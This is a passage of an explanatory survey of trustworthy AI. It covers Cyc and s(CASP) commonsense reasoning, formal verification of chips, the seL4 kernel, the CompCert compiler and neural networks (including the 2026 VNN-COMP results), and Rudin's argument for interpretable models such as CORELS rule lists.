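The method is proof by refutation, as with Ana's loan. The program assumes that the parent is not smiling and looks for a contradiction. Axioms 6 and 1 together imply that people love their daughters, so this parent loves this daughter. By axiom 5, the parent knows that she is walking. She has never walked before, so by axiom 4 she has accomplished something significant. By axiom 2 the parent is happy, and by axiom 3 the parent smiles, which contradicts the assumption.

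Every step is logically valid, but Lenat and Marcus put "theorem proving" in quotation marks because most of the axioms are default rules, which can have exceptions. Some parents don't love their children, for example, and some happy people don't smile. Lenat and Marcus therefore call the result "just a strong argument" and warn that such reasoning can go wrong, especially in long chains.

An argument can weaken quickly as it gains steps that are only usually true. If it has ten steps, and each holds 95 per cent of the time independently of the others, the chance that all ten hold is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. If the steps are not independent, the chance could be as high as 95 per cent, when the exceptions all occur in the same cases, or as low as 50 per cent, when no two occur together. The conclusion may also be true for another reason when the argument fails, since the parent could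 be smiling at a camera.

Lenat and Marcus write that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. If each step held independently 95 per cent of the time, such an argument would hold less than 1 per cent of the time. For the whole argument to hold 90 per cent of the time, each step would have to hold about 99.9 per cent of the time. Many steps are more reliable than that because they rest on definitions, such as axiom 6. But a reader who sees a hundred valid steps still has to ask how many are defaults and how often each default fails. The trace lets the reader ask this, which a bare answer does not, but it doesn't make the conclusion reliable.

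Cyc handles exceptions mainly by collecting arguments for and against each answer and applying further rules to choose between them. Suppose Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Most Spaniards mainly speak Spanish at home, but in Lenat and Marcus's example most residents of Vitoria mainly speak Basque. Cyc prefers the more specific argument and concludes that Fred speaks Basque. Preferring the more specific argument is easy to follow and often sensible, but it is a rule of thumb and gives no probability that the conclusion is right.

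### Expressive logic and slow inference

Lenat wanted a formal language that could express almost anything people say to each other. "Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother" have the same grammar but different logical structures. The first means that one person is king to every Swede, while the second means that each Swede has a mother, who may be a different person for each. A logic needs variables and words like "every" and "some" to distinguish the two. It needs more than these to express one person's beliefs about another's plans, because one statement then contains another.

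Many symbolic systems give up this expressiveness for speed. A knowledge graph, for example, stores facts as pairs of things joined by a relation, such as "Paris, capital of, France". Programs can search it quickly, but it cannot easily express the difference between the two sentences about Swedes.

CycL uses higher-order logic, which allows statements about other statements and about relations. This makes proof search very slow. A general prover can try combining any two statements that match, and every result becomes a new statement to combine with the rest. With 20 million assertions, there are about 200 trillion pairs to start with. Good indexing rules most of them out, but the search still grows at every step. Lenat and Marcus say that reasoning fast enough in highly expressive languages is an unsolved problem.

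To speed up reasoning, Cyc's engineers stored the same knowledge in several forms. The CycL version is for expressing the knowledge, and the others are for specialised reasoners, each of which solves one type of problem quickly. To answer whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a general prover might have to follow dozens of links from city to state to country and so on. A reasoner for this type of relation works out all the indirect links in advance, so it can look up the answer in one step. Another reasoner applies the quadratic formula, and a third balances chemical equations. Cyc had 20 reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. They take turns working on a problem, starting with the one that can make progress most efficiently, until they solve it or run out of time.

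Cyc's general theorem prover was meant to be the last resort. Lenat reports in a footnote that more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out. His team switched it off about ten years before the paper, and he says the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster.

If Lenat is right, Cyc lost little by this in practice. But the smiling parent example suggests that a few general rules of logic are enough, while the footnote shows that Cyc depends on a large collection of special-purpose reasoners. An error in any of them could put a false step into an argument. In Lean, the kernel would reject such a step. The reasoners also bring back the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. When Cyc was too slow for a new application, the team showed its reasoning to human experts, asked how they avoided such long chains, and often built another reasoner from the answer.

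### The case for trustworthy AI

Lenat and Marcus list 16 capabilities that they think a general AI needs before people can trust it where errors have serious consequences. The first is explanation. A user should be able to keep asking "why?" and get more and more basic reasons, ending in first principles or accepted facts. MYCIN's tetracycline rule would have failed this test. They also want the system to record the source of every fact and rule, so that a person who doubts a conclusion can see where its premises came from.

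The list also includes revision. Most knowledge is true only by default, so the system must be able to withdraw a conclusion when new information arrives, and in critical uses it may have to tell people that it has done so. The system also needs self-knowledge, meaning an accurate picture of what its knowledge does and does not cover. Lenat and Marcus write that it should not present wild guesses as confidently as well-supported answers.

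Cyc seems well suited to the first of these demands. It records each step of an argument and the source of every fact and rule, and it uses templates to turn the argument into stilted but readable English. It also allows exceptions and exceptions to exceptions, so new information can override a default. The case for self-knowledge is weaker, because Lenat and Marcus give no test of whether Cyc can detect gaps in its own knowledge.

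They also acknowledge Cyc's other shortcomings. Its knowledge is often not broad or deep enough, it understands ordinary language less well than the chatbots of 2023, and it is often too slow for conversation. They therefore propose combining Cyc with a language model. Cyc could check the model's statements and reject false ones, or generate millions of obvious truths for the model to train on. The model could translate English into CycL, which would help with the bottleneck.

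They tried the translation once, with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. The English sentence asked whether "you" had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The result impressed the Cyc team at first glance, but it had the date touching the object, included nothing to represent "you", and gave several relations the wrong names. Lenat and Marcus hoped that Cyc could repair such drafts. Most of this was still a plan in 2023. Researchers have since built working systems that combine language models with other kinds of logic.

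Their best practical example of explanation comes from a project with the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group. Statistical analysis had linked patients' genetic mutations to their diseases, but many of the links were noise. Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could account for each link. One chain ran from a mutation through about ten steps to weakened bones, and implied that the patient would also have slightly raised vitamin D. Researchers could check predictions like this against the patient database.

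The clinic's project used explanations to test a hypothesis, but the same approach would not reveal how a language model works. If a model gives an answer and Cyc then derives it, the derivation may be a good reason to believe the answer, but it is only a post-hoc explanation in Lipton's sense.

### What outsiders could check

Nearly all of these figures and examples come from the people who built Cyc. Marcus was not neutral either. His obituary, *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, describes his co-author as the first person "to try really hard" to make symbolic AI work. Yet in 2015 Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had complained that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc's contents, capacities and limitations. The 2023 paper gives totals and worked examples but no error rates, whereas MYCIN had at least been tested in a small blinded trial.

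Limited access is part of the reason. A system can keep a complete record of its reasoning and still be closed to everyone except its owner and customers. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls Cyc a "magnificent experiment" but adds that he never managed to use it himself. Cycorp, which owned Cyc, released a free version called OpenCyc, but it contained only a small fraction of the knowledge base, according to *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025).

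Cyc found commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc's makers considered it ready for business and that the Cleveland Clinic was using it to help find patients for clinical studies. Critics judge Cyc by its larger ambition. Lenat had predicted that once it contained enough knowledge, it would learn by reading and by running its own experiments. *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) quotes an essay by Yuxi Liu, who writes that this breakthrough never came and concludes that the project failed after about 30 million assertions and $200 million.

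The published totals fit that verdict. Lenat's 1995 figures work out at about 10,000 axioms per person-year, and the later total of thirty million assertions over 2,000 person-years works out at about 15,000. The numbers are rough, and some of the labour went into programming, but a system that had begun to teach itself should have raised the rate much more.

In 1995 Lenat asked how far users would get with something simpler that lacked common sense, and predicted that experience would settle the question. Thirty years later, Chaudhri and colleagues reported on a workshop of more than 50 researchers and wrote that the question was still not conclusively settled. They acknowledge that much of the progress on tasks Lenat had in mind for Cyc, such as machine translation and understanding speech, came from neural networks and knowledge graphs. They still want a large body of knowledge that people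 can inspect and verify, because a language model's knowledge is mostly implicit and comes without formal guarantees. But they propose an open collection of modules that many groups would maintain, nearly the opposite of how Cycorp worked.

### s(CASP): the same demands with fewer mechanisms

A smaller open-source program called s(CASP) offers another way to reason with defaults. Tudor, Zeng and colleagues argue in *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) that it can meet Lenat and Marcus's 16 demands without Cyc's 1,100 reasoners. They add two more demands, detecting inconsistencies and reasoning about several possible worlds.

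The program uses answer set programming, a form of logic programming that handles default rules and exceptions. Two rules might say that X flies if X is a bird and nothing shows that X is abnormal, and that X is abnormal if X is a penguin. To determine whether a penguin called Pengu flies, s(CASP) works backwards from the question, as MYCIN did. It establishes that Pengu is a bird, checks for abnormality, finds the penguin rule and returns no. These steps serve as the explanation. When a query fails, the user can query the opposite and see the proof.

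Most answer set solvers start by replacing every variable with every object it could stand for. With 1,000 objects, a rule with three variables would produce a billion copies. Because s(CASP) skips this step and explores only what the question requires, it can in principle work with larger knowledge bases. Related algorithms can learn default rules from examples, so people do not have to write them all.

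Tudor and colleagues point to several working applications, though each is far narrower than common sense. In a restaurant chatbot, a language model translates the customer's words into logic, and s(CASP) works out what information is missing and what to recommend. Another system plans household tasks in a simulated home, often in under a second. A third applies legal rules that leave room for an official's discretion. A guide to the antipsychotic drug clozapine, made by the Finnish company Forsante, has passed the most significant outside check, certification under the European Union's rules for medical devices.

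The comparison with Cyc is less convincing. Tudor and colleagues did the scoring themselves, without access to Cyc, and gave s(CASP) full marks on 17 of the 18 demands and Cyc on seven. They failed Cyc on fluency with "every" and "some", but they had redefined that demand as coping with missing information, and CycL can express the difference between everyone having the same king and everyone having their own mother. They also gave s(CASP) full marks for speed and for broad, deep knowledge, yet their conclusion lists as future work both faster execution and building a large foundation of commonsense knowledge "like Cyc already possesses".

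## What formal proof has achieved for software and for neural networks, 1994 to 2026

Cyc and s(CASP) are meant to reason about everyday life, where most rules have exceptions and people can rarely say exactly what counts as a right answer. Automated reasoning has had more success in computer engineering, where engineers can often specify a correct result exactly.

### Chips, a kernel and a compiler

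In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes got divisions wrong. For example, 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 is about 1.33382, but the chip returned about 1.33374. The cause was a lookup table with a few missing entries. Intel offered replacements and took a charge of $475 million.

Ordinary testing could easily miss such a fault. A division takes two numbers of up to 64 bits each, so there are 2^128 possible pairs, or about 3 × 10^38, and the Pentium failed on very few of them. A proof can cover every pair, and the short specification requires only that the chip return the exact quotient, correctly rounded. J Moore, Thomas Lynch and Matt Kaufmann soon used a theorem prover to show that the division routine of AMD's K5, a rival chip, met this specification. Intel also adopted formal methods, and in 2009 its engineers reported relying mainly on proof,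 rather than testing, to check the part of the Core i7 processor that carries out calculations.

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls every other program's access to memory and hardware. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) presented what they believed was the first formal proof that a complete, general-purpose kernel does what its specification requires. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, a language closer to the machine's own instructions.

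Trustworthy Systems, the research group that built the seL4 kernel, counts 200,000 lines of proof script (about 3,500 printed pages) for the 7,500 lines of C that the proof covers, or roughly 27 lines of proof per line of code. The whole project took about 25 person-years, including kernel design and research on new tools.

Klein and colleagues described the kernel at three levels: an abstract specification of what each operation should do, a detailed design, and the C code. They then proved that every step the C code can take matches a step in the design, and that every step in the design matches one in the specification. Much of the work went into proving more than 150 invariants, which are statements that must be true before and after every operation, for example that no two kernel objects overlap in memory.

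It follows that the kernel never crashes or enters an infinite loop, and that a malicious program cannot take it over by sending it malformed requests. The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code, processor cache management and hardware were correct. The team later extended the proof to the compiled machine code, so users no longer had to trust the compiler.

Klein and colleagues accepted the cynic's objection that the proof only shows that the code has the same bugs as the specification. But the specification is a third as long as the C code when both are in the same notation, and it uses simpler concepts, so people are more likely to notice a mistake in it.

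CompCert, a C compiler, allows a rare comparison between proved software and ordinary software of the same kind. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, and Xavier Leroy and his colleagues proved that the instructions CompCert produces behave as the C source code prescribes. In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah tested CompCert and several mainstream compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. If a program gives different results when translated by two compilers, at least one of them has made an error.

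The researchers found hundreds of bugs in the mainstream compilers. In a passage quoted on the seL4 project's website, they wrote that the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith could not find wrong-code errors, despite about six years of processor time. Such errors make the translated program silently do the wrong thing. Csmith had found errors in earlier versions of CompCert, but in parts that the proof did not cover. The evidence is unusually good because outsiders did the testing and used the same tool on every compiler.

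### Amazon's access policies

Some uses of automated reasoning need no long hand-written proofs. Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, uses it to analyse access policies, the rules that determine who may read or change a customer's data. Suppose that a policy allows a request if it comes from the company's own network or asks for a file in the "press" folder, unless the file is a draft. (This policy is invented.) For a request r, this amounts to

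allowed(r) = (company(r) or press(r)) and not draft(r).

An SMT solver checks whether outsiders can get in by looking for a request that satisfies both allowed(r) and not company(r). It finds one, an outsider's request for a finished press release. If the owner removes the exception for the press folder, no request can satisfy both conditions, and the solver proves that outsiders have no access through any request, including those testers would not have thought to try.

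In AIwire's *Amazon Taps Automated Reasoning to Safeguard Critical AI Systems* (2024), Neha Rungta, director of applied science at AWS, said that a setting that blocks public access to stored data guarantees that a customer's store will not grant unrestricted public access, "not today or any time in the future". The guarantee does not cover whether the policy admits the right employees. Rungta said that the work mainly requires expertise rather than computing time, and that finding out whether the rules for a complex system are right takes a great deal of work. AWS announced a related check on chatbot answers that same week, though ordinary language is much harder to formalise than an access policy.

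### Bugs in verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research programs with machine-checked proofs. Each program keeps copies of the same data on several computers, which is hard to get right because messages can arrive late, twice or not at all. The researchers read the code and used a tool that disrupted network traffic and file operations. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong data.

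None of the bugs was in the protocols, the procedures that keep the computers' copies consistent, although the researchers spent more than eight months looking for them there. When they examined known bugs in mature systems without proofs, they found many in the protocols. The proofs therefore seem to have prevented bugs in the parts of the systems they covered.

Eleven bugs were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. Verdi's shim, for instance, worked only if a single call to the operating system returned a client's whole request. When a request arrived in pieces, the server crashed while interpreting the first piece. Chapar was designed for a reliable network but sent its updates by UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. If the network duplicated an old update, the server applied it again and could overwrite newer data.

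Two more bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request exactly once, so a server could carry out a request more than once and still meet the specification. MIT's lecture notes on the research, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, point out that a specification may guarantee too little or too much. The other three bugs were in the verification tools, and two of these could make an incorrect program pass verification.

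A proof about a program P always has the form "if the assumptions A hold, then P meets the specification S". When the network breaks an assumption in A, the proof remains valid, but we can no longer use it to predict how P will behave. When S leaves out something that users need, P can meet S and still fail them. The proof still narrows the search for errors. The faulty components typically had only a few hundred lines of code, and Fonseca and colleagues built a testing tool for such components that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

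Their study covered only three research prototypes and could have missed bugs. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, Jones (2017) argued that formally verified systems should be compared with systems checked by other techniques, to see which technique gives the most reliable software for the same resources. The study did not address this question, which is a fair one given that one small kernel took 25 person-years.

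Proving a design correct is also different from proving the code correct. Many programmers write their own versions of Raft, the protocol that Verdi uses, from a formal specification. Antithesis' *finding bugs in raft implementations* warns that such code is only as sound as the programmers' assumptions. Antithesis sells software testing and so has an interest in this conclusion, but it also says that Raft programs would have many orders of magnitude more bugs without a formal specification.

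### Why proof is harder for neural networks

Many neural networks consist largely of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and returns z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) notes that each of these two cases is linear, as is the rest of such a network. Standard software solves linear problems quickly, but a proof may have to consider every combination of the ReLUs' cases.

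Take an invented network with one input x between −1 and 1, two ReLUs u = max(0, x) and v = max(0, −x), and the output y = u + v. We want to prove that y never exceeds 1. As x can be positive or negative, we don't know in advance which case applies to either unit, so there are four combinations:

1. x ≥ 0 and −x ≥ 0. Then x = 0 and y = 0.
2. x ≥ 0 and −x < 0. Then y = x, which is at most 1.
3. x < 0 and −x ≥ 0. Then y = −x, which is at most 1.
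4. x < 0 and −x < 0. This is impossible.

The property holds in all of them. With n undecided units there are up to 2^n combinations, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 units.

Verification programs avoid most of this work by calculating bounds. A unit max(0, x + 3) would need no splitting, because x + 3 is positive for every x between −1 and 1. In the example, u and v both lie between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. That is enough to prove that y never exceeds 2.5, but not that it never exceeds 1. The program therefore splits the problem at x = 0 and calculates the bounds again. For x ≥ 0, v is 0 and y equals x, so y is at most 1. The other half works the same way. The best current tools alternate between bounding and splitting, and use graphics processors to do many of the calculations at once.

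No known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. *Reluplex* (2017), the paper that introduced an SMT solver for ReLU networks, includes a proof that the problem is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but that a fast general method for finding one would also solve every SAT problem quickly, and nobody knows how to do that. The proof turns logical formulas into networks, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For example, "a or b or c" becomes

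1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c),

which is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. Further units rule out values between 0 and 1.

Symbolic systems have the same worst case. A rule base can encode the same formula, and checking whether any set of facts satisfies all its conditions is then a SAT problem. For rule languages as powerful as full Prolog, no program can answer every such question. Hand-written systems are often easier to verify in practice because people can design them with the proof in mind. To simplify the proof, the seL4 team avoided several features of C and kept interrupts mostly off while the kernel ran. Nobody sets a network's weights by hand, although some training methods favour networks that are easier to verify.

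Reluplex's first large test was ACAS Xu, a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions. It uses 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs and five inputs, such as the distance, direction and speed of another aircraft. Each network scores five possible advisories, including "clear of conflict" and various turns. One property to prove was that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is near, straight ahead and approaching.

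*Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that Reluplex lets a ReLU's input and output be temporarily inconsistent, repairs the mismatch as it goes, and splits a unit only when necessary. Reluplex could therefore handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could, but running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers have compared verification tools in an annual competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 tools and 3,373 problems in the main track. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, which had a limit of about two minutes each.

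Many of the other problems concern local robustness, which means that small changes to an input must not change the network's answer. Let x be an image that belongs to class c, and let ε be the largest change allowed in any pixel value. The network is robust at x if it assigns class c to every image x′ for which

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 94 per cent of the problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The table shows its results on some of the networks.

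| Network | Weights | Property proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16 (photographs) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet classifier (photographs) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers (small photographs) | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

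How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. The tool proved all 18 properties of VGG16, some of which allowed changes to a single pixel, but left many problems unsettled for transformers about two thousand times smaller. Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, contain operations more complicated than ReLUs. The success rates are not directly comparable because the organisers of the transformer problems had removed the easiest ones and those with known counterexamples. The 36 counterexamples for the traffic signs are also useful results, since each shows a weakness in a classifier.

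Training can make networks easier to verify, but it can also make them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give figures for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs on which ordinary networks exceed 95 per cent accuracy. One network trained for provable robustness classified 83.5 per cent of the images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 66.0 per cent when each colour value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent.

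Eight of the 13 verification tools at least once gave a wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, the fourth-placed tool 94 times and an unfinished newcomer 955 times. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors, even though its developers built it in two months using a language model, mostly Claude Opus 4.8, to write the code.

A lack of recorded errors is weaker evidence than a checked proof, because the organisers often don't know the right answer. They can test a counterexample by running the network on it, but they generally accept a claim that none exists unless another tool finds one. The tool ACT, for example, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, compared with the winner's 123, but gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. Ladner and colleagues hope that the competition will eventually require tools to produce proofs that others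 can check, as Lean's kernel checks mathematical proofs.

Proofs about neural networks also depend on assumptions about the systems that run them. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and different software may round them differently. If an input is very close to the boundary between two classes, a rounding difference can change the network's answer. The organisers could make such cases reproducible only by always checking counterexamples on the same software and hardware.

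### Computing cost and missing specifications

Better tools may continue to reduce the computation that proofs require. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) reported that the networks and specifications became larger and more complex every year from 2020 to 2022. But the vision transformers in the 2026 competition still had fewer than 80,000 weights, while large language models have many billions.

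Even unlimited computing power would not let anyone prove that a car's camera system recognises every pedestrian. ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, works with distances, angles and speeds, so its designers can express "near, straight ahead and approaching" as ranges of numbers. Nobody knows how to define a pedestrian in terms of pixel values in the same way. Proposals to prove advanced AI systems safe face a similar problem, because they need a formal definition of harm.

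Local robustness avoids this problem by starting from a picture that a person has already labelled. The proof covers only pictures almost identical to that one, so it does not show that the network will recognise the same pedestrian from another angle or in a different coat. If the label is wrong, the proof can show that the network gives the same wrong answer for all of those pictures.

Other substitutes have similar gaps. One set of problems in the competition comes from sentence classifiers meant to make chatbots safer, for example by detecting when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The researchers reworded each sentence in several ways, converted every version into 30 numbers and drew the smallest box containing the results. The network had to give the right class for every point in the box. The winning tool proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples for the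 other 662. But a successful proof covers only the box, and a rewording nobody tried may fall outside it.

In another set of problems, one network generates pictures of a vehicle at a requested distance and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The task is to prove that the estimate is close to the requested distance. This avoids defining what a vehicle looks like at 20 metres, but the learned system that replaces the definition may misjudge the distance.

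## Readable models against accurate ones, 2001 to 2026

A readable model, such as a short list of rules or a small formula, can still be learned from data. The usual objection is that such a model predicts less accurately than a neural network. If that were always true, a hospital that insisted on understanding its diagnostic model would have to accept more wrong diagnoses.

### The belief in a trade-off

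The American statistician Leo Breiman described the trade-off in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), an essay urging his colleagues to judge models by how well they predict. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. He gave random forests, a method he had developed in which many trees vote, an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability.

In 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, included a chart of the trade-off between readability and accuracy in its call for proposals for its explainable AI programme. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objected in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that the chart had no data behind it and no units on its axes. She also doubted that anyone could fairly compare a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep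 neural network from 2018 and conclude that readable models are inaccurate.

There was already evidence that the gap was often small. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work from more than 15 years earlier by the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often reach over 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones. Whether the remaining difference matters depends on how the model is used.

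### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. People often try to explain a black box by training a second, simpler model to imitate it, which Rudin argues cannot fully work. If the imitation matched the black box exactly, the black box would be unnecessary. If it agrees only 90 per cent of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the user doesn't know which.

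Even an imitation that closely matches a black box's predictions can explain them wrongly, because two models can reach the same outputs from different inputs. Suppose a black box predicts whether someone will be arrested again from their age and criminal record. In the data Rudin has studied, both are correlated with race. An imitation could therefore use race to make nearly the same predictions, and its explanation would then be that a person is likely to reoffend because they are black. This would mislead a judge, since the black box never used race.

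Rudin thinks ProPublica, an American news organisation, made this mistake in 2016 when it studied COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica fitted a simpler model that included race, then accused COMPAS itself of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond race's correlation with age and criminal history.

Other explanations are accurate but leave out too much. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that a network relied on but doesn't show how the network used them. Rudin shows two such maps for a photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same.

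Rudin's alternative is to use a readable model from the start. She argues that this does not always mean giving up accuracy. There is often no trade-off when the data are structured, that is, arranged in a table with meaningful columns such as age or income. In a 2018 contest, FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that readable models did as well as black boxes on the contest's data, and her own team won a prize with one.

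She also argues that readability can improve accuracy. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed data set. Interpretable results helped her team find errors in the data and false assumptions, and fixing these made a bigger difference than the choice of algorithm.

Rudin explains why accurate, readable models should exist using the Rashomon set, a term that Breiman's essay had made popular. The set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event, contains all the models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. Because data are limited, it is often large and varied, so it probably includes some simple models. Rudin presents this argument from probability as a theory. It does not guarantee a readable model for any particular problem or provide a way to find one.

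Finding a readable model as accurate as a black box can take a lot of computing time and expertise. Rudin thinks the effort is worthwhile when a bad decision could ruin somebody's life. She suggests that the law could forbid black boxes in some high-stakes uses wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter version, in which whoever deploys the black box must prove that no such model exists. It concedes that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, be allowed for these decisions. Rudin's milder alternative would only require organisations to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

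### A rule list for predicting re-arrest

Rudin's best-known example comes from a program called CORELS, which learns short lists of rules. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, ran it on the records of 6,907 people from Broward County, Florida, who had received a COMPAS score before trial. The task was to predict who would face a new criminal charge within two years. A typical result reads:

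1. If the person is 18 to 20 years old and male, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

The researchers split the data into ten parts and tested the program on each part after training it on the other nine. The lists were right 66.5 per cent of the time on average, and COMPAS 66.0 per cent. The difference was much smaller than the variation between the ten tests, so the two were about equally accurate.

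CORELS looks for the rule list with the lowest score, which is the share of training cases the list gets wrong plus 0.005 for each rule. Adding a rule must therefore lower the error rate by at least half a percentage point to be worthwhile. CORELS had about 122 possible conditions to choose from, enough for about 1.8 million ordered lists of three rules and 211 million of four.

The program avoids checking most of the possible lists. Suppose it has found a three-rule list that is wrong in 33 per cent of cases, for a score of 0.345, and then considers a list whose first two rules already get 34 per cent of all cases wrong. Later rules cannot undo those errors, so no list that starts this way can score below 0.35, and the program discards them all. When nothing remains to check, it has proved that no list built from these conditions scores better on the training data than the best one found.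 The proof does not cover new cases, which is why the researchers also needed the ten tests.

COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of a typing error, about 73 per cent of forms (1 − 0.99^130) would contain at least one error. The rule list uses only three facts, so the figure would be about 3 per cent.

The example is weaker evidence for readable models than it may look. Both methods were wrong about a third of the time, so the short list may have matched COMPAS mainly because COMPAS is not very accurate. COMPAS also was not learned from data, as the short list was. Rudin notes that experts designed it, and that its documentation suggests people could understand it if its owner published the details. However, Angelino and colleagues report that their lists also matched random forests, which is better evidence against the trade-off.

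Reading the list does not settle whether it is fair. Both methods wrongly predicted re-arrest more often for black people than for white people. Black people in the data were on average younger and had longer records (4.4 crimes compared with 2.6), and the list uses both age and criminal record. Angelino and colleagues say it is unclear whether their lists are fair, but that a model is much easier to argue about when everyone can see it.

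### The gap on tabular data in 2025 and 2026

Most recent work on readable models for tables uses additive models. The loan formula, z = 4 − 5d − 0.6m, is a simple one. A generalised additive model replaces each straight-line term with a curve,

z = b + f(d) + g(m),

so that the first missed payment, for example, can count more than the fifth. A reader can look at each curve separately. Some versions add terms that depend on two inputs at once, which a reader can view as a contour map.

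*BAM* (Koike, 2026) compares several of these models on six data sets. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds its curves from many small decision trees. Koike's own model, also called BAM, allows only smooth hills and valleys on its contour maps and used 15 of them. The table gives results for two of the data sets. The diabetes score is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen person with diabetes above a randomly chosen person without it.

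| Model | Error in predicting bicycle hire (lower is better) | Score on diabetes data (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 141.9 | 0.825 |
| EBM, single inputs only | 99.8 | 0.829 |
| BAM | 66.0 | 0.824 |
| EBM with pairs of inputs | 49.4 | 0.831 |

The choice of model hardly matters for diabetes, but for bicycle hire the simplest model's error is almost three times the best one's. Koike attributes the gap between the single-input models and BAM to interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another. Eight in the morning might be busy on a working day but not on a Sunday, and a model that adds one number for the hour and another for the day cannot represent this.

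The most accurate model in the table belongs to a family that researchers usually call readable, but Koike argues that its curves and contour maps are often too jagged to interpret or to check against expert knowledge. The trade-off between accuracy and readability can therefore also occur among models called readable.

*XNNTab* (2025) also finds that the gap depends on the data. It compares readable models with XGBoost, a popular program that adds many decision trees together into a model too complex to read. On one data set, logistic regression scored 0.701 out of 1 and XGBoost 0.716. On another, the scores were 0.358 and 0.974. The paper's own readable neural network came within 0.02 of XGBoost on six of the seven data sets and was 0.064 behind on the other. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) similarly describes additive models as competitive with neural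 networks on tables, particularly small ones, but weaker when predictions depend on many inputs in combination.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison of readable methods, tested 16 of them on 216 data sets. EBMs and programs that search for a short formula did best at predicting quantities. No method was consistently best at sorting cases into two classes, and the properties of a data set did not help predict which method would do best on it. Methods that aim for very small models took much longer to train. The study did not include black boxes, so it cannot measure the accuracy gap between them and readable models.

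Meanwhile, black-box models have improved. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) compared 16 methods on 51 data sets and found that tabular foundation models did best on the smaller ones. Developers train these neural networks in advance on many tables. Given the labelled rows of a new table, the networks predict the missing labels without further training. By 2026 TabArena's public leaderboard had 109 entries. *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a developer's report on one tabular foundation model, puts the model fourth, behind rivals including LimiX-2 and Kumo-Tabular.

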